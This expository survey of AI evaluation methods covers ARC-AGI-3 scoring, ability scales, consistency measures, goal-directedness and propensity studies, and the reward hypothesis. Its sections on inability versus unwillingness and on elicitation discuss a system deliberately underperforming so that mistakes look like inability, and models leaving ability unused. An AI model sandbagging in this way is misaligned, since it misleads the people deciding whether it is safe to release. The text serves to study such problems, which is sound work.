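XLand's goals came from a fixed set of conditions, so a program could always check them. An ordinary sentence can describe a result that no designer listed in advance, and the agent then needs a way to recognise when it has finished. *SIMA 2* acknowledges that its agent has trouble with very long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and goal verification. The agent also has a short memory, because it has to respond quickly. An agent told to collect ten objects may fail because it loses count, even if it can find and pick up every one.

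### A goal that the agent has to discover

The ARC Prize Foundation built a test whose instruction contains almost no information about the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells, without letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The system learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning. It has to work out the rules and the objective by trying actions and observing their effects, much as the learner in the two rooms had to find out which room gave the reward.

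Each game has several levels, and the score depends on how few actions the agent needs. Let $h$ be the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and $a$ the agent's number. The agent's score for the level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a limit on the extra credit for beating the human figure. An agent that needs twice as many actions as people do scores 25%. The tester stops the agent at five times the human figure, so the lowest score for completing a level is about 4%. Later levels count more: in a game with five scored levels, their weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15.

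This rule strongly favours speed. An agent that completes the first three levels in as many actions as people take and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. An agent that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, although it has worked out every objective.

The report's statement that humans can solve all the games reflects how the foundation chose them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed it. The human baseline for each level also excludes everyone who failed that level, so the agents are compared only with people who succeeded.

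Scores rose quickly after the launch in March 2026, when the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100.00% for GPT-6.2 in November. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97%.

Part of the rise comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other uses OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations.

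| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model is the same in both columns, so most of its failures with the standard harness came from losing information between turns, not from an inability to work out goals. GPT-6's 99.95% was obtained with the better harness, which makes the jump since March look larger than it would if all the scores came from the same conditions. Even so, the best result with the standard harness is more than a hundred times the best score at launch.

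With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded. The model recorded objects, rules and planned moves in a compact notation it made up as it played.

*ARC-AGI-3* calls one of the abilities it tests "goal-setting", but the designers fixed a winning condition for each level and the agent has to infer it. A system could excel at this without having any preference about what to do when there is nothing to win. ARC Prize itself says the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

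### Estimating ability from difficulty

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues try to estimate a quantity that does not depend on a test's mix of easy and hard tasks.

Eighteen scales each describe one kind of demand a task can make, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension or knowledge of the natural sciences. Level 0 means the task makes no demand of that kind, and the highest level is 5 or above. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of a group of five people who rated a sample of the questions.

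A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To find it, Zhou and colleagues select the questions for which no other demand is higher, calculate the success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success at level } h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - h)}},$$

where $k$ sets how steeply it falls and $\theta$ is the ability. When $h = \theta$, the probability is one half.

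Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, answered 62% of the selected natural-science questions correctly, and its curve gives an ability of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues consider what would happen if the test repeated its 699 hardest questions 500 times. The average would fall below 40% because almost all the questions would be at level 5. The success rate at each level would stay the same, so the curve and the ability of 4.3 would not change.

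This resembles the area under the difficulty curve described earlier, and the two usually give the same number. But here a written scale defines each level, so difficulty no longer depends on which systems have taken the test. Separate scales also help explain failures. In one of the paper's examples, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, however strong its third is. In tests that state the goal in words, this could help separate trouble with a complicated request from trouble with the work.

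The method protects the estimate against changes in the number of questions at each level, but not against every change in what else those questions demand. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, which applies the scales to 21 models, gives an example of a system with an ability of 6 in the formal sciences, such as mathematics, and 1 in the natural sciences. The system will probably fail a question that demands level 4 in the formal sciences and level 3 in the natural sciences. The method counts this as a failure at level 4 in the formal sciences and leaves it out of the calculation for the natural sciences, even though the system's weakness is there. Adding many such questions would lower the system's estimated ability in the formal sciences.

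The same analysis found that the strongest models had passed level 5 on every group of scales. No question in the collection is rated above 5, so ability estimates above that level are extrapolations. The questions are also text-only and involve no tools, so the published scales don't yet cover most of the agent tasks in this section.

### Right once and right every time

An average over single attempts also doesn't show whether a system would succeed again. Kelly and colleagues measured this by asking 18 models each of 544 questions six times. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of a simple task, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming.

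They report the success rate on one attempt and a stricter measure of consistency. Imagine drawing four of the six answers to each question in a family. The model is consistent on that family only if all sixteen are correct. With $c_j$ correct answers to question $j$, the probability of this is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

Suppose a model gets 23 of the 24 answers in a family right, a success rate of about 96%. Three questions have all six answers correct, so each contributes a factor of 1. The fourth has five correct and contributes 5/15, which lowers the model's consistency to one third.

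The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one attempt, but their consistency averaged 86%. Small differences in accuracy on one attempt also became large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in accuracy and 29.4 points behind in consistency.

Some drop is inevitable because sixteen successes are harder to achieve than one. If a model succeeded 97% of the time and its failures were independent, it would get all sixteen answers right only 61% of the time. The leading models do much better than that because their failures cluster on particular questions.

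GPT-6.2 Astra, an extreme case, gets 97.8% of questions right on one attempt and 97.5% right on all four of four attempts. Repeating a question rarely changes the result, since the model nearly always fails the same few. Those questions are spread over different families, which lowers its consistency to 92.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, is unreliable in the ordinary sense that its results vary between attempts. It gets 68.7% of questions right on one attempt, 83.6% right at least once in four attempts, and 52.6% right every time.

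Kelly and colleagues describe the gap between succeeding at least once in a family and succeeding every time as a failure to use a capability reliably. That description fits the smaller model better than the leading one. Their upper measure gives full credit for a family if even one of sixteen answers is right, so a model can get full credit even if it can never answer one of the four versions. Much of GPT-6.2 Astra's gap may come from specific questions it cannot answer.

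The researchers kept only questions that had made at least one model fail while they were writing the test, so the figures don't estimate how often models fail on everyday requests, either. A single person answered 90.8% of the original versions correctly. Nobody asked the same people to answer all four versions repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. A user who knew this could trust a model more with text than with pictures. Users couldn't learn this from either the average or the consistency score alone.

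### Which goals the tests leave out

An instruction can express nearly any goal, but these tests use a narrow selection, mostly goals that are useful to somebody. SWE-bench Verified uses requests that programmers had already fulfilled, and AA-Briefcase uses work that a business might pay for. No test in the index includes a goal such as making a program slightly worse every day, or counting the grains of sand on an island, which is the goal of an agent Bostrom imagined.

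The goals are also ones that somebody can check. A program can inspect a database or run some code, and a judge can compare two reports. It would be much harder to grade an attempt to make a town friendlier over twenty years. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do best in fields where they have enough background knowledge and where training can provide exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Goals with exact feedback are the easiest both to train on and to test, so the averages are probably too optimistic as a guide to other goals.

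Finally, these tests mostly use goals that developers permit. Developers train their models to refuse some harmful requests, so a test made up of such requests would measure willingness as well as skill.

ARC-AGI-3 is a partial exception, because winning one of its games has no use outside the test. It shows that systems can pursue rather arbitrary objectives, but each objective still has a definite end that a program can recognise.

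A high score on the tested goals puts only loose limits on the average over a wider set. Suppose the tested goals have a total weight $w$ in the wider set and a system's average on them is $s$. Its average on the other goals could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so its wider average lies between $ws$ and $ws + (1-w)$. If $s = 0.9$ and $w = 0.2$, the wider average could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.98. Narrowing this range requires either tests of the missing goals or a reason to think that success carries over to them.

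## Telling inability from unwillingness

Even on the goals a test includes, a low score may mean that the system can't achieve the goal, or that it can but didn't pursue it. Someone deciding whether the system is safe to release needs to know which is true, because a system that can do something dangerous but declined during the test may do it for a user who asks in another way.

### One score, two unknowns

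Suppose an agent in the four rooms takes up the tester's goal with probability $u$. When it does, it reaches the named room with probability $c$, which is its capability. The rest of the time it wanders, and ends up in the named room one time in four. Its average score is

$$S = u\,c + (1-u)\times\tfrac14.$$

Suppose an agent succeeds by chance in 25% of the trials where it doesn't try. A score of 0.55 could then come from an agent that always tries and succeeds 55% of the time, one that tries in 60% of trials and succeeds in three quarters of those, or a perfect navigator that tries in only 40%. More trials would make the score more precise but wouldn't show which agent took the test, because the score gives only one equation for two unknowns, how often the agent tries and how often it succeeds when it does.

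If trying is no worse than wandering, the score puts the agent's capability between 0.55 and 1 and means that it tries in at least 40% of trials. Adding more goals doesn't by itself narrow the range for capability, because the agent's willingness and capability may both vary from goal to goal, so each goal can add two unknowns. The tester needs a second measurement, under conditions that change the agent's willingness to pursue the goal but not its capability, or the reverse.

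### Competence and performance

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's *competence*, or knowledge of the language, from *performance*, or what the speaker says on a particular occasion. Fluent speakers make mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and these mistakes are poor evidence about the grammar they know. Capability is analogous to competence, except that it covers skills as well as knowledge.

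Several things can lower a system's performance without changing its capability. The system may pursue another goal, like the fixed-goal agent, and its success at that goal may reveal this. It may refuse, which usually shows in the transcript. It may pursue the given goal with little effort, for example by guessing where it could have checked. It may also do badly on purpose because a low score serves some other goal. This last case is the hardest to detect from results, since the system can choose mistakes that look like inability.

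### One model, two sets of safeguards

Developers sometimes separate ability from willingness on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. When the safeguards flag a request to Fable, a less capable model usually answers instead. In most Claude applications, this is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). Much of Fable's unwillingness therefore comes from the software around the model.

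Giving both products the same test should show how much the safeguards lower the score. Anthropic's benchmark table has figures for both 5.2 products on only one test. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the previous pair on another test.

| Test | Version | Fable | Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 5.2 | 74.6% | 75.3% |
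| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical tasks at a command line) | 5.1 | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 5.2 | not given | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 5.2 | not given | 89.6% |
| De novo binder design (proteins) | 5.2 | not given | 85.1% |

The gap between the 5.2 products is only 0.7 percentage points, but it comes from a test on which the safeguards apparently made little difference. The table gives only Mythos's scores in the fields the safeguards are meant for, where the gap should be widest.

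The 5.1-point gap amounts to three or four of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. paddo points out that these tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, not cybersecurity. paddo also considers the gap real because each score has a standard error of about two points. But the difference between two independent scores with that error has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the gap could still be chance. Anthropic's footnote is better evidence, because it attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened.

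Mythos's scores may not show its full capability either. In a passage that paddo quotes from the 5.1 system card, Anthropic says the fallback models answer some requests that Mythos would have refused. Removing the outer safeguards doesn't remove any reluctance that Mythos acquired in training.

Testers without access to Mythos have to decide how to count refusals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how they did this for an earlier version, Fable 5. The testing firm Vals AI tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Vals AI sent refused questions to Opus 4.8, the score was 93.18% and Fable 5 ranked second, but it fell to 94th, with 55.56%, when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

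Neither figure measures Fable 5's capability, because one includes another model's answers and the other counts every refusal as inability. But if both come from the same set of answers, they give some information about it. Opus 4.8 must have answered 37.62% of the questions correctly, so Fable 5 answered at most 62.38%. Fable 5 got 55.56% of all the questions right, which is at least 89% of those it answered. A tester could instead report its accuracy on the questions it answered, but this would restrict the goal distribution to the questions that the safeguards let through, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

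The overall Vals Index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. Someone looking only at this average would not have noticed that the system was refusing more than a third of the questions on a science test.

### Drawing out a better performance

A tester who suspects that a system could do better can try to bring out more of its ability, which researchers call *elicitation*. The easiest way is to write a better prompt. If a system completes 40% of a set of tasks after one prompt and 70% after another, 40% was not its limit. Changing the surrounding software can also raise a score, as it did for GPT-6 on ARC-AGI-3. Carro and colleagues list access methods, settings, tools and computing budget among the background conditions of an evaluation, and any of these can lower a score.

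Write $S_e$ for the system's expected score under method $e$. Because the system can achieve each of these scores, its capability $C$ is at least as high as the best of them:

$$C \ge \max_e S_e.$$

Failed prompts don't set an upper limit on a system's ability, since an eleventh prompt may work after ten have failed. Failure on ten varied prompts is still some evidence of inability, especially if the same prompts have drawn out unused ability in similar systems.

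Even the lower bound can be too high. Measured scores vary by luck, so the best of fifty prompts will probably look better than it is. The tester should run it again on new tasks. A prompt can also contain part of the solution. If the tester tells an agent that C is the second door on the left, the agent's success shows only what it can do with directions.

An incentive gives the system its own reason to pursue the tester's goal. Suppose the fixed-goal agent wants to be in A, and the tester promises it an hour there each time it reaches the named room. If the agent understands and believes the offer, it will go to B, C or D when told to, and its score will rise from 0.25 to 1. An agent that goes to A out of habit will not respond, and neither will one that wants something the tester hasn't thought of, so a failed incentive is only weak evidence that the agent is unable to reach the other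 rooms.

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on selected examples. The tester can do this without knowing the system's goals, by rewarding the system for acting on the instruction until it does. But if the tester trains the fixed-goal agent on all four rooms and it then reaches them all, it may have learnt the routes during that training, in which case the bound applies only to the fine-tuned agent and not to the original.

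A better design trains the agent only on routes A and B and then tests it on C and D. Success on C and D must come from ability the agent already had, or from skills general enough to carry over from A and B. The fewer examples the training needs, the less likely they are to have supplied the skill. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have learnt only to choose between A and B. A system that underperforms deliberately might also keep doing so despite the training, so fine-tuning doesn't give an upper limit on ability either.

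### Comparing a task with its parts

A lower bound on a system's ability doesn't show how much of that ability the system leaves unused. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to measure this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define *goal-directedness* as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Earlier work on AI often equated goal-directedness with success, which makes an agent that tries hard but lacks ability seem less goal-directed than it is.

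Let $R_\pi$ be the total reward of an agent with policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_0$ be a policy that acts at random. Let $\Pi_c$ be the set of all policies with the agent's own level of relevant capability, $c$. The agent's goal-directedness is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

The numerator is how far the agent gets above random performance, and the denominator is how far above random it could get by making full use of its capabilities. A value of 1 means the agent makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than random. A negative value means it does worse than random, and a value above 1 suggests that the researchers have underestimated its capabilities.

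For example, an agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, which are 9.5, 8.5, 6.5 and 5.5 cm high. Two blocks chosen at random make 15 cm on average. Suppose the agent can measure well enough to find the best pair every time, which makes 18 cm, but half the time it carelessly uses the third block instead of the second. Its towers then average 17 cm, so

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{17 - 15}{18 - 15} \approx 0.67.$$

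Another agent also averages 17 cm, but its measurements are so poor that it could not do better by trying harder, so its goal-directedness is 1. The two agents perform equally well, but under this measure the first agent's shortfall counts as low effort and the second's as limited ability.

The formula also solves the four-room equation. There the random score is 1/4 and the score with full use of ability is $c$, so goal-directedness is $(S - \tfrac14)/(c - \tfrac14)$, which equals $u$. Using the formula still requires finding $c$ without relying on the same performance that produced $S$.

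Everitt and colleagues do this by testing the parts of a task separately. Their models act in Blocksworld, a text-based simulation in which a model can measure, pick up and stack up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the model knows that it can repeat them. Its accuracy therefore depends largely on how many measurements it averages. One measurement of a 9 cm block is typically off by about 0.9 cm, while the average of nine is typically off by about 0.3 cm.

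| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, in words only | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
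| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance | All of these |

For Information Gathering, the researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors over many trials. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size. Suppose the simulation draws errors of +0.2, −1.4, +0.8 and −0.1 cm for the four blocks above. The builder measures them as 9.7, 7.1, 7.3 and 5.4 cm, chooses the first and third, and builds a 16 cm tower. The average over 10,000 such simulations predicts how well the model would do if it measured as carefully in the larger task. The predictions for the other tasks combine the results of several subtasks in a similar way.

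In March and April 2025, the study tested eight models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google; GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI; and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. The study left out reasoning models because these often invented the simulation's replies. Since the tested models are also several generations old, the results are more useful for judging the method than for judging current systems.

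Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. It then built suboptimal towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. They seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the gap was within the margin of error.

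Goal-directedness didn't simply follow performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to what their separate abilities predicted. The GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others at Plan and Execute, so their goal-directedness was lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also recorded how many times a model measured a single block and how persistently it rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Both gave a similar order, with some exceptions among the Gemini models. This suggests that the measure reflects a lasting feature of each model, at least within Blocksworld.

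The researchers also encouraged Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in the Information Gathering task, and in another version told it that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, most clearly with five blocks. But even the encouraged model performed far below the level predicted from its separate measurements. A tester who relied on the encouraging prompt would have had a valid lower bound on the model's capability but a poor estimate of it.

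### What the subtasks assume

The method assumes that models put full effort into the subtasks. If they don't, it underestimates capability and overestimates goal-directedness. Suppose the builder in the earlier example is just as careless when it has only one block to measure. Its subtask results might then predict towers of 17 cm instead of 18 cm, and its measured goal-directedness would be 1. An agent that is equally lazy on everything therefore looks fully goal-directed, and so does one that deliberately does badly on both the whole task and its subtasks.

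Everitt and colleagues argue that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. Otherwise, they point out, the models would have appeared fully goal-directed, or the length of the text would have explained the drop in their performance, and neither happened. This is good evidence that the models used less of their ability on the larger tasks, but it does not show that they used all of it on the small ones. Their unused ability may therefore be larger than the study found.

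Inability can also be mistaken for unwillingness. Someone who can juggle and can recite a poem may be unable to do both at once, and we wouldn't call this unwillingness. Combining skills is itself a skill, and the formula counts a lack of it as low goal-directedness unless that skill is included in $c$. In the logs, the models nearly always had the right approach, although every task except Information Gathering needed a hint that the first arrangement they thought of might not be the best. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about taking more measurements is also hard to explain as a failure to see what the task required. The evidence therefore favours low effort as the explanation in the measuring tasks, but leaves more doubt about tasks where the difficulty is coordinating many steps.

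The cause of low goal-directedness is also unclear. The study measures commitment only to the goal in the prompt, but developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops taking measurements for that reason is pursuing another goal, possibly very effectively.

The fixed-goal agent is an extreme case of this. If a tester already knows that it can reach every room, its goal-directedness is 1 when the instruction is to go to A. For each of the other rooms it is

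$$\frac{0 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} \approx -0.33,$$

and the average of the four values is 0. For the random agent, which has no unused ability, both parts of the fraction are 0 and the measure is undefined. The formula therefore distinguishes two agents that have the same average score.

Subtasks might not show whether an agent is unable or unwilling, though. If the tester asks the fixed-goal agent to walk to the stairs or open the door of C, it goes to A. It therefore appears unable to do these things either, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it can't navigate. Subtasks help with systems that take up small goals more readily than large ones, but this agent takes up neither. Starting it from different places would help, because it would find its way to A from all of them, but that would show only that it can reach A.

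### Tendencies with a right amount

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe in more detail the tendencies that distort performance. They start from the S-shaped curve that Zhou and colleagues use to estimate ability, which gives the chance of success as $\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, $\theta$ is the system's capability, $b$ is the task's difficulty and $a$ sets how steep the curve is. In this model, more capability never lowers the chance of success, but a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15, but a very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500.

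They therefore give each question a band of suitable propensities, from $b_1$ to $b_2$, and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_1)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_2 - \theta)\big).$$

Now $\theta$ is the system's propensity. The factor $A$ makes the probability of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band, and a further adjustment makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, so that the probability stays near one half at both ends. The gamble has a band from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a basic slope of 1, a system at −1, the middle of the band, always chooses correctly. The probability of a correct choice is about 0.90 at level 0, 0.54 at 1 and 0.17 at 2. If the upper end of the band goes to infinity, too much of the propensity is never harmful, and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

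The width of the band depends on the stakes. If a red pot contains $100 and a blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red can make a system choose the worse pot. If the blue pot contains $200, only a strong preference for red will do so. The researchers can ask many questions with different bands and find the value of $\theta$ that makes a system's pattern of right and wrong answers most likely.

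The researchers wrote rating scales from −3 to +3 for four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being introverted or extraverted, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the tendency to answer questions about things one does not know. GPT-4.1 used the scales to assign a band to each question. Each propensity had about 250 multiple-choice questions, which were deliberately easy. Nearly any unbiased model could answer them correctly, so the researchers could attribute wrong answers to propensity. This method tries to make ability irrelevant, whereas Everitt and colleagues divide a task into parts.

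The researchers tested the method by instructing 12 models to behave with seven different levels of bias. In most cases the measured propensity closely followed the instruction, with a correlation of 0.9 or more. This is a good check on the method because each model answered the same questions every time, so only the instruction could have caused a systematic change. The test is less informative about how a model behaves without such instructions, where there is no known right answer.

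One of the exceptions was Llama 3.2, which still tended to hold back answers when instructed to be overconfident. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say that it may have been unable to follow the prompt or may have resisted it, and their measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

### How much propensities add to prediction

If propensities affect performance, knowing about them should help predict which questions a model will get right. The researchers tested this with 360 questions about short passages, making half of the questions impossible to answer from the passage. A model does well only if it answers the answerable questions and declines the rest. For each model and instruction, the researchers trained a separate program to predict success from the questions' ratings on 18 capability scales. They then added ratings for propensities.

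They judged the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When the models were instructed to be neither too cautious nor too confident, the average AUROC was 0.673 with capability ratings alone, 0.689 after adding ratings for ultracrepidarianism, and 0.693 with all four propensities.

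The gain was less consistent on six general benchmarks, including questions from law school and civil service exams. Adding propensity ratings raised AUROC by only 0.0015 when the program had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, which is too little to rule out chance. When the program predicted results on a benchmark it had not trained on, the gain was 0.019, which means it would put about 19 more pairs out of every thousand in the right order. Ten of the 12 models showed an improvement in this test.

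So propensities carry some information that capability ratings miss, though not much on tests of this kind. This may be partly because exam questions rarely give a model much opportunity to show caution or sociability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and in dealings with other agents. The added ratings also describe the questions rather than the system, so they help the program learn where a particular model tends to go wrong but don't show whether it was unwilling or unable to succeed.

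### A larger set of propensities

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li et al., October 2026) extended the approach to 28 propensities, including risk aversion, the need for power, conscientiousness, altruism, and values such as tradition and security. GPT-4o generated the battery's 8,376 questions from expert-written scales.

Each question states a goal and offers three options. One option serves the goal, another expresses the bias, and the third is wrong for an unrelated reason. In an example from the cooperativeness scale, a drone has to lift a heavy beam and can either lift it in step with five others or refuse and try alone. The questions therefore measure how strongly a tendency pulls a system away from a goal somebody else supplied.

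As a check, GPT-5.1 assigned a band to each finished question without seeing the intended one. Its band matched the intended one exactly at both ends for 30.5% of the questions and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. That is reasonable agreement on a seven-level scale, but it shows only that two language models interpret the scales similarly. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the questions to estimate any system's propensities. They also warn that applying concepts from human psychology may produce misleading explanations of machine behavior.

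None of the 28 scales directly measures readiness to take up a stated goal, though conscientiousness and conformity come close. To test the fixed-goal agent, a tester would need to add a scale for preferring room A, similar to the one for preferring red. The agent would then score at the extreme end, because it goes to A no matter how much depends on reaching another room. The random agent would not fit any position on the scale well, because its successes would be unrelated to the bands. The method would therefore separate the two agents if the tester had thought of A as something an agent might prefer.

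The test would not show whether the fixed-goal agent could reach the other rooms. An agent that knows only the way to room A would give the same results on every question as an agent that can go anywhere but cares only about A. They would behave differently only if the tester gave them a reason to go to another room. Choosing that reason requires some idea of what the agent wants, which some measures are designed to infer from its behaviour.

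## Reward-based definitions of intelligence and their alternatives

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence scores an agent by the reward it collects. Three different claims could support that choice, and they are easy to confuse:

- A reward function can express every goal. This is the *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, put forward in 2004.
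- Maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.
- Intelligence consists in getting reward.

The first claim is about what a tester can ask for, the second is about what training can produce, and the third is about what a score means. Any of them could be true while the other two are false.

### Can a reward function express every goal?

If a goal is just one fixed way of behaving, a reward function can trivially express it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a designer can give a reward of +1 for every action the desired policy would take and −1 for any other, which makes the desired policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider this standard too weak. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a useful reward function must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

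Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, therefore treat a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes. An outcome is a whole history of observations and actions, or a lottery over such histories. They prove that a reward function can express these preferences exactly when five conditions hold:

1. *Completeness*: the goal ranks any two outcomes, or counts them as equally good.
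2. *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third outcome, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
4. *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

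The first four are the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern used in their theory of rational choice. They guarantee a utility function whose expected value reproduces the preferences. A designer who may use the whole history can turn it into rewards at once, by paying the agent the change in utility at each step. The fifth condition is needed for a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. The utility $u$ of a step $t$ followed by a history $h$ is then

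$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already found tasks that no Markov reward can express. In a simplified version of one, an agent turns left or right at a junction, reaches the same second junction either way, and turns left or right again. The task is to turn a different way each time, so left-right and right-left are good, while left-left and right-right are bad.

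Let the rewards be $a_L$ and $a_R$ for the two turns at the first junction, and $b_L$ and $b_R$ for those at the second. The totals for the two good routes add up to

$$(a_L + b_R) + (a_R + b_L),$$

and those for the two bad routes add up to

$$(a_L + b_L) + (a_R + b_R).$$

These are the same four numbers, so the sums are equal. But if each good route earned more than each bad one, the first sum would be larger, so no choice of rewards can express the task. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks $b_L$ and $b_R$ by the same factor. The task breaks the fifth condition because right is better than left after a left turn but worse after a right turn, and multiplying a difference by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot change its sign.

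A reward that depends on the agent's history can express this task exactly, by giving 1 at the second junction if the agent turns the opposite way from its first turn. Legg and Hutter's environments can give such rewards because they may take the whole history into account, so this example is not an objection to universal intelligence. It matters more for the zero-shot agents described earlier, which receive a reward for each state. They could be given this task only if the state recorded the first turn.

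Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting, they found some sets that no Markov reward could single out. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists.

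Rewards with memory can also represent some attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate consider someone who prefers a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. This preference can be modelled by valuing a total by its square root, which gives about 2.24 for the sure reward and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. They prove that, with the usual discount factors, no Markov reward can transform totals in this way across all possible histories. A reward with memory can do so if the reward at each step equals the increase in the square root of the total so far.

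Goals that break one of the first four conditions are a more serious problem. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as it can while breaking no more than one parcel a day on average. Plan A makes 10 deliveries a day and breaks one parcel. Plan B makes 20 but breaks two, so A is better. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the robot follows its plan or stays at home. Plan A then averages 5 deliveries and half a broken parcel a day. Plan B averages 10 deliveries and one broken parcel, which is allowed, so B is better. Mixing both plans with the same alternative has reversed their order, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and a matching one for continuity.

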